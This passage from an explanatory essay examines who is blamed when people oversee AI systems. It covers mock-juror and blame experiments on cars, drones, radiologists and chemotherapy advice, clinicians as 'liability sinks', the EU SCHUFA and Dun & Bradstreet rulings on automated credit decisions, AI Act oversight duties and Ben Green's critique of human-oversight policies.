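This is not strong evidence against Elish, because participants in the advice experiment never rated the judge who followed the advice, who is the one who could become a moral crumple zone. Participants also rated blame and liability lowest of the eight kinds of responsibility, perhaps because a new crime depends mainly on the defendant, so there was little blame to divide. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores to reduce their own responsibility. To test whether that works, researchers would have to ask people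 how much they blame the judge.

### How responsible the overseer feels

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge their own responsibility, rather than somebody else's as in the experiments described so far. Their 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. On each flight the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

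People who had only one action available felt much less responsible than everyone else, but people with two options felt no less responsible than people with six. The number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in ranked ratings, a large effect, by a standard calculation from the published statistics.

Participants with one option also made better decisions on the first nine flights, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available. Those with two or four options did no better than those with six. Participants could all refuse to act, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call refusing a "pseudo-choice" because it would not have saved the drone.

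An employee who can only accept or reject an AI recommendation is in much the same position as the participants who had one option. If outsiders judge that employee as Robyn's readers judged Robyn, the employee could get most of the blame for a decision that felt like the machine's. An organisation might try to make employees feel more responsible by adding a second option, however poor. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such false choices, because they would not give employees any real control.

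### Whether developers escape blame

Developers escape some of the blame in these experiments, but usually not all of it. In the studies by Awad and colleagues, some participants rated the company instead of the car, and gave it similar ratings. When a human and a machine shared control and both failed, the machine's side was still rated between about 49 and 60 points in the first two studies. Manufacturers received much less blame in the Robyn study, where participants put most of the responsibility on the driver. Liu's participants blamed manufacturers more, because the automation was clearly at fault.

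In the drone experiment, participants with only one option felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared instead of moving to someone else, which looks more like a responsibility gap than a moral crumple zone. However, participants may also have had a selfish reason to rate themselves leniently.

The way researchers ask about blame can change the answer. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo found that people blamed an AI more when they thought of it as having a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Most of the driving experiments used separate ratings, but the Florida jury had to divide the fault, so a developer might receive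 less blame in court than those experiments suggest.

None of the main experiments included a separate question about the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. Beckers and colleagues asked about the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and Faas and colleagues asked about the overseer, the system and the developer. This omission may not matter much for a privately owned car, but Uber set the conditions of Vasquez's job, and a hospital or bank usually sets the conditions its staff work under. These experiments cannot show how much people would blame an employer if asked.

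### How far the results apply to real cases

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes online reading about an imaginary event. Many were young. In the first bail experiment, 68% were under 35, and 59% described themselves as liberal. Awad and colleagues argue, plausibly, that imaginary cases are less of a problem when people judge strangers than when they predict their own behaviour. But jurors, unlike these participants, hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and must decide together. Mock-juror studies of doctors who use AI come somewhat closer to those conditions.

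Verdicts can differ from blame ratings. The Key Largo jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee, whereas the average ratings in the nationally representative sample, converted to shares, put about 51% on the human and 49% on the machine. But the jury knew that McGee had been reaching for his phone, and it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which have no equivalent in a blame rating.

Newer experiments test different situations rather than repeating these studies exactly. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously, with neither simply supervising the other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how people judge cause, blame and foreseeability when AI is part of a chain of events that leads to harm. Neither paper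 can show whether the gap among the general public is closer to 3 points or 17.

Experiments may also underestimate how much blame falls on operators in real life. After Three Mile Island and the Tempe crash, managers and officials helped shape the first public accounts. Participants in an experiment instead read a neutral summary, written by researchers who have nothing to lose if people blame the machine.

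## Doctors who are advised by AI

A diagnostic aid might mark a suspicious area on a scan or suggest a dose, but a doctor decides what to do, whereas Autopilot and Uber's software steered the car. If the decision turns out badly, the doctor is usually the easiest person to sue, even when the software contributed to the mistake. In mock trials, radiologists did worst when they had overruled software that turned out to be right. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a radiologist was negligent for following or rejecting an AI's advice.

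### How the software enters a radiologist's work

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm uses a patient's electronic data to make a recommendation. The clinician weighs it against everything else, including an examination and a conversation with the patient, and then accepts it or makes their own decision. In England, National Health Service guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that the clinician may be legally accountable for it.

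Most radiology aids do slightly less than this. They highlight parts of an image and suggest diagnoses, but the radiologist still writes the report. The radiologist may look at the scan only after the AI has marked it, or may first read it without the AI and then again with the AI's findings. Some institutions store those findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer may later be able to show what the software flagged.

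Developers have a commercial reason to keep the doctor in this role. Lawton and colleagues point out that software sold as support for clinicians is cheaper and faster to bring to market than software sold as diagnostic. The label can also affect who is liable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, suggests a simple rule under which the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that was used correctly, while clinicians are liable for an assistive tool even if the AI made the error. The review acknowledges that the law has not yet settled the question. But if courts follow this rule, a company can greatly reduce its legal risk by keeping a doctor in the process, whether or not the doctor has time to add anything.

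### Why patients sue the doctor first

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm of a kind the duty covers. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the "standard of care", so a wrong diagnosis is not enough to prove malpractice. American courts have traditionally defined this standard as the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, and rely on expert witnesses to describe it. Some courts now ask what a "reasonable physician" would have done.

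A radiologist can therefore miss a tumour without being negligent, but a jury may be hard to persuade. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a trained professional for missing it. The radiologist's position is worse if software flagged the abnormality, because the warning came before the harm.

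Suing the software maker is much harder than suing the doctor for negligence, which requires less evidence. Lawton and colleagues explain that in England the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the product, which takes expensive expertise when nobody can easily explain how the AI reached its output. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software, and a program supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a "product" under it. If the program did come with hardware, a court would look for defects at the time of supply and ignore later updates. The maker could also use the state of the art at that time as a defence.

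The patient also knows that somebody can pay. Under "vicarious liability", a hospital has to pay for an employee's negligence, but only after a court finds the employee at fault. A doctor who loses can in principle ask the developer for a contribution, but would have to prove that the developer was liable too, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

American patients face similar obstacles. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) warn that patients may struggle to bring such claims, let alone win them, until the courts adapt. Developers don't always escape such claims, though. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the 51 software cases they reviewed included *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a court found a viable claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled doctors.

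Contracts can protect the developer further, as they did in the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson died after a clinic used HeartWise's screening tool for heart abnormalities, and his widow sued HeartWise, two doctors and others. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to the doctors. A patient would not normally see or agree to such a licence. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as a reason to consider similar contracts, and suggests that marketing and training materials should describe AI tools as an adjunct to independent medical judgement.

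Mello and Guha advise healthcare organisations to limit their own risk by negotiating these licences carefully. An employed radiologist is unlikely to have any say in the negotiations.

### Right or wrong, followed or overruled

The doctor's legal exposure depends on whether the AI was right and whether the doctor followed it:

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Low. The patient gets the right diagnosis or treatment, so there is usually no harm to sue over. | High. The patient can argue that the doctor had a correct warning and dismissed it. |
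| **AI is wrong** | Moderate. The doctor still answers for the decision, but jurors may be more forgiving because the software made the same mistake. | Low. The doctor has prevented the harm, but gets no legal credit for it. |

Doctors have to decide whether to act on an AI's advice before they know whether it is right. If the AI flags a bleed that the radiologist cannot see, ordering another scan will cost some money and worry the patient, but dismissing the flag could lead to a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University who studies how jurors judge radiologists, fears that this will encourage "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

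Doctors who provide standard care are traditionally protected from liability even if the patient does badly. A doctor could therefore reject correct but unusual treatment advice from an AI, give the usual treatment and face little legal risk. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* conclude that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already intended to do. They regret this, because an AI that was better than doctors would sometimes have to disagree with them.

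### What mock jurors decided about radiologists

Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Each case had five versions, which the researchers assigned at random. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either flagged the problem or missed it too, and some of these versions also gave the AI's error rate.

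In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Support for the patient therefore rose by about 17 points when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, but fell by only 6 when it agreed. Each group had at most about 260 people, so a 6-point difference could easily be chance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

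Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, whether the AI had flagged the problem or missed it. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third once participants knew the "false omission rate", the share of scans marked clear by the AI that contain an abnormality. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

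The extra blame has some basis beyond prejudice in favour of machines, because a correct warning suggests that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But the strength of that reason depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and the AI flags 9 of those along with 99 healthy ones. More than 90% of its flags are then wrong, and even a very good radiologist has to dismiss most of them. A jury that hears only about the one correct flag cannot know how often the AI is wrong.

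*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the team that varied how the radiologist worked. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with the flag, 74 of 140 did (52.9%).

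The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so participants were responding to how careful the radiologist was. Part of the benefit may come from the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, rather than from the second look. Even so, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

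### What mock jurors decided about treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject treatment advice from AI. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. They excluded most of the others for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the results. Participants read about an AI system that advised a doctor treating ovarian cancer to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability.

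| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Treatment given | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 |

Accepting standard advice protected the doctor most. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and provided standard care gained no protection. Participants rated that doctor slightly below one who followed the software's recommendation to give five times the usual dose. The legal scholars' advice to use AI only for confirmation may therefore be less safe before a jury than in legal theory.

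Tobia and colleagues interpret the two accepted recommendations as mistakes by the AI and the two rejected ones as correct. Their participants therefore agreed with Bernstein's on the main point, that it is worse to overrule an AI that is right than to follow one that is wrong. But both teams asked only about patients who had already been harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong should still overrule it, because preventing the harm also prevents the lawsuit.

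These figures are not estimates of how often doctors would lose real cases. Participants did not hear opposing experts, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers on both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. The ratings of treatment decisions are averages on a scale, so they can't be converted into a percentage of verdicts.

Other research suggests that hospitals, like developers, escape blame, a possibility that the main experiments with cars did not test. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that had adopted the technology. The researchers think responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls how the technology is used.

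### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", meaning a professional who ends up facing the legal claims for harm that an AI system contributed to. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A liability sink is the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, described himself in the article's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

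They argue that the usual arrangement leaves clinicians with two poor choices. Clinicians can accept advice they cannot examine, or set it aside and work largely as they did before. Reaching their own conclusion first and then checking it against the AI helps only if the two agree. For example, a doctor using a diabetes system may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgement. The law treats the decision as hers whether or not she follows the recommendation.

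*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even if the hospital pays. The hospital pays because a court has found the clinician at fault. Clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. They often cope by learning from the mistake, according to Lawton and colleagues, and this is much harder if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

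They prefer software that gives information instead of a recommendation. A diabetes system, for instance, could predict the results of each treatment, which the doctor and patient would then discuss. The doctor would then understand the decision well enough to be more comfortable accepting liability for it. This would probably improve the consultation, but it may not improve the doctor's legal position much. Most radiology aids already work roughly this way, and Bernstein's mock jurors were still harsher on radiologists who had dismissed a flag.

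According to Porter and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the liability-sink article, it is unjust to hold an individual morally responsible unless that person helped to cause the harm, could in practice have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care expected towards others. The duties of the job should be achievable in practice, clear, suited to the context and compatible with the person's other duties.

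### Whether the doctor has effective control

A radiologist who misses a visible bleed usually has far more control than the pilots of Flight 447. The images are in front of her, she has trained for years to read them, and she can write whatever she concludes in the report. She does not need to know how the AI works to look again at the place it marked. If she also has enough time, she passes all four parts of the working test and it is fair to hold her responsible. She would have had to answer for the same mistake without the software, so it would be odd to excuse her because the hospital bought it.

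Doctors have less control over some other kinds of advice. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check what data the AI used. Experts also told Bettelheim that triage software can misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge. That doctor has no effective control because she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

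Even in radiology, the argument depends on radiologists having enough time. Mock jurors were much more sympathetic when radiologists read each scan twice, but Bettelheim questions whether they have time to do this. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, suggests that radiologists could spend the time AI saves on educating patients, but a hospital could just as easily have them read more scans.

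If the hospital sets a pace that leaves a radiologist no time to look at a scan again, her duty to check the AI conflicts with her duty to keep up. The job then fails Porter and colleagues' criteria, and her responsibility for the scans she has to rush is largely nominal. If two radiologists using the same software missed the same bleed, only the one without time to look again would be a moral crumple zone. A patient could in principle sue the hospital for how it organised the work, but Lawton and colleagues expect a claim against the clinician to be easier to establish.

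Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcomes. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Courts, insurers and doctors' groups in 2026

Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that there were few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. *Sampson* is relevant because of its licence, but it did not involve a radiologist deciding whether to trust an AI's reading of a scan. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees American courts concluding that companies in general are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, AI companies may eventually be sued alongside doctors more often.

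In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI, claiming that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT had kept him from seeking treatment before a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and no substitute for medical care, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026). Winters's claim is unproven, but the lawsuit is some evidence for the liability-sink argument, because he had no clinician to sue over the chatbot's advice and sued the developer instead.

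*Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a Bizcommunity article giving a malpractice-insurance perspective, warns that a doctor who signs off on an AI's misdiagnosis is liable for it. Following the AI does not by itself meet the standard of care. The article says that insurers want notes explaining why the doctor agreed or disagreed with the software, but its closing checklist asks only for notes on disagreements. Doctors who follow the checklist will find it less work to agree, a problem Sterz and colleagues foresaw with a duty to explain.

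Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well the software performs. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

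Five months earlier, the AMA had adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Doctors can't easily claim the final say over a decision and also refuse to answer for it. The proposed protection makes most sense where a hospital requires doctors to use the software or the doctor cannot check its inputs. It is much harder to justify for a radiologist who had the scan and enough time to read it.

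## Credit scoring and the legal test for a real human decision

A loan officer may have only a score from another company, with no explanation of how it was calculated, whereas a radiologist who overrules software can at least look at the scan. European law addresses this problem more directly than malpractice law does, because it restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. Judges therefore have to distinguish human decisions from computer decisions that a human has merely signed. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily enough. The EU's newer AI Act instead requires a human overseer for credit scoring, though some researchers doubt that people can do that job.

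### Article 22 and the incentive to add a signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

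The word "solely" gives companies an obvious loophole. A bank could have an employee sign every refusal that its software recommends, and then claim that a human made the decision. The signature would also help the bank avoid disclosing the "logic involved", because the GDPR's right to that information applies mainly to automated decisions.

Ben Wagner, who studies technology and human rights, called this arrangement "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). He meant a process that is fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps the result. His examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media content moderation. Wagner argued that most rules cover either human decisions or machine decisions, so a rubber-stamped decision can escape both sets of rules. His criteria for meaningful human involvement include enough time,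 suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information and the authority to change the result. These criteria are nearly the same as the working test.

European data protection authorities had anticipated the problem in guidelines revised in 2018, which warn that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly says that Article 22 does not apply if a person at the bank really decides, but that "pretended" involvement is not enough. But a rejected applicant cannot see what happened before the employee signed.

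### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as those others have. In the SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

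OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It would not tell her which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

This left OQ without anyone who could answer for the refusal. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied making the decision. The lender had formally made the decision but generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

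The Court of Justice considered three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and the Court of Justice accepted this as enough.

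It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

Under the Court's reasoning, if the decision happens when SCHUFA calculates the score, an employee who later signs the refusal cannot turn it into a human decision. The Court took this approach because, if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them, and the applicant would lose the right to an explanation. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

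The Court described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it, but the judgment did not ban credit scoring or give OQ her loan. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. They had serious doubts, because the German rules covered the use of a score but not its creation.

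No individual was publicly blamed in this case, so it is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. An employee deciding on loans at OQ's lender would still have little control over the outcome. She might know something that the score leaves out, such as the reason for a missed payment, but she could not check the score itself. She would also have little incentive to override it, because her employer would see the mistake if she approved a loan despite a low score and the borrower defaulted, while nobody would find out if she refused someone who would have repaid.

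### How much reliance is too much

The Court did not say what share of decisions must follow the score before a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also wrote that the score plays a "determining role", which sounds like a stricter requirement, and based its conclusion on refusals in "almost all cases". A bank and a rejected applicant could therefore reasonably disagree about whether refusing 70% of applicants with low scores meets the test.

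The finding from Wiesbaden was about how often a low score leads to refusal, which is different from the share of refusals that low scores explain. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them have low scores. Loan officers refuse 97 of those 100, and they refuse another 300 applicants for other reasons. A low score then leads to refusal 97% of the time but accounts for only about a quarter of all refusals. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* therefore overstates the finding when it describes the banks as following the scores for almost all credit decisions.

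Law360 also reads the ruling as applying even where humans were involved. That is a fair inference from the reasoning, but the Court had no evidence about how any loan officer had worked. An academic commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depended on a factual finding by the German court. A lender in another case could dispute that finding.

A careful loan officer will usually agree with an accurate score, so even a very high rate of agreement doesn't prove that employees are rubber-stamping. To distinguish her from a careless one, a court would need to know how long she spent on each file, what else she looked at, and whether her overrides tended to be right. The lender has records of this that the applicant lacks. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the lender put some deliberately wrong scores into the files and counted how many its staff caught.

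The test also makes the credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score could be an automated decision at a bank that relies on it heavily and background information at one that doesn't. An agency could presumably ask lenders in their contracts not to rely too heavily on the score, but that would be another formal safeguard that perhaps nobody would check.

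It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court worried about a gap in protection when the agency, the lender and the applicant are three separate parties. When the bank does its own scoring, the applicant can ask the same organisation for both the decision and the explanation. But an employee who signs whatever the bank's own software recommends has no more control than one who signs what SCHUFA recommends. It would be strange if a bank could avoid Article 22 by buying the software instead of the score.

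### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

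An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The company gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in her position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and of its result.

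To satisfy this right, the company must explain in plain language which of the person's data it used and how. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say that it would have approved CK if she had lived at her address for two more years.

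The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that wants to protect information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling makes human review more useful, because a reviewer who learns that a low score depended on an old address can correct the mistake. Without that explanation, the reviewer can do little more than repeat the score. But the right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, and the employee who handles the complaint may not be given one. Explaining AI decisions to other people also raises its own problems, and researchers have interviewed staff who have to do this.

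### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology law. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, interprets the proposal the same way.

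The change might reduce the number of nominal overseers, since a bank that may openly automate a decision has less reason to pretend that an employee made it. But applicants would lose some of their protection, and the Commission could get the same benefit by enforcing the existing rule against sham reviews.

The proposal has met resistance. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June 2026 two committees of the European Parliament published a draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but the Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers'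 *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 stays as it is until the two agree on a final text with the Commission.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the GDPR, a company can avoid some obligations by involving a human, but the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but never a system that profiles people. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so a credit agency can't avoid these rules by arguing, as SCHUFA did, that it only prepares a score for the lender's decision.

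Article 14 covers what the "provider", usually the developer, must build into the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a bank. Compared with the working test, their duties leave a gap:

| What the overseer needs | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits and interpret its output | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works |
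| Skill | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Let overseers disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Give overseers the necessary authority and support |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither article mentions time, so a regulator who objected to an employee having thirty seconds per file would have to argue that this makes oversight ineffective or support inadequate. The omission matters because time pressure is one of the easiest ways for an employer to make a qualified person approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

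The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems the right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly harms them. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision.

None of this protects loan applicants yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI part of the omnibus to 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline.

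### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules like these rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from different countries, all of which make this assumption. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

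Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, online participants used an algorithm's risk score to help predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court. Their predictions were worse than the algorithm's alone, even though they could see its answer. They also could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, because an explanation can make people trust bad advice as well as good advice.

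Green then argues, more controversially, that requiring oversight that does not work may be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the program that supplied the risk scores in Lima and colleagues' bail study, partly because the score could not determine the sentence and judges kept their discretion. Once people accept that reasoning, officials no longer have to show that the algorithm is good enough. If it fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green connects this directly to Elish's moral crumple zones.

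He would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Green's review shows what the policies assume, but it doesn't measure what happened after governments adopted them. It also concerns public agencies, and the second half of his proposal, public approval, would be hard to apply to a bank, which has no voters. The first half would transfer more easily, since a financial regulator could require a bank to prove that its loan officers catch bad scores.

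### The best defence of oversight duties

The strongest evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. When the score was wrong, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

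Unlike Green's online participants, the hotline staff were experienced in the work and could use the family's records and what the caller had told them as well as the score. Both results are consistent with the working test, because people oversee an algorithm better when they know something it doesn't. Loan officers are closer to the hotline staff if they have payslips and an hour to talk to the applicant, but closer to Green's participants if they have only a score and a queue of applications.

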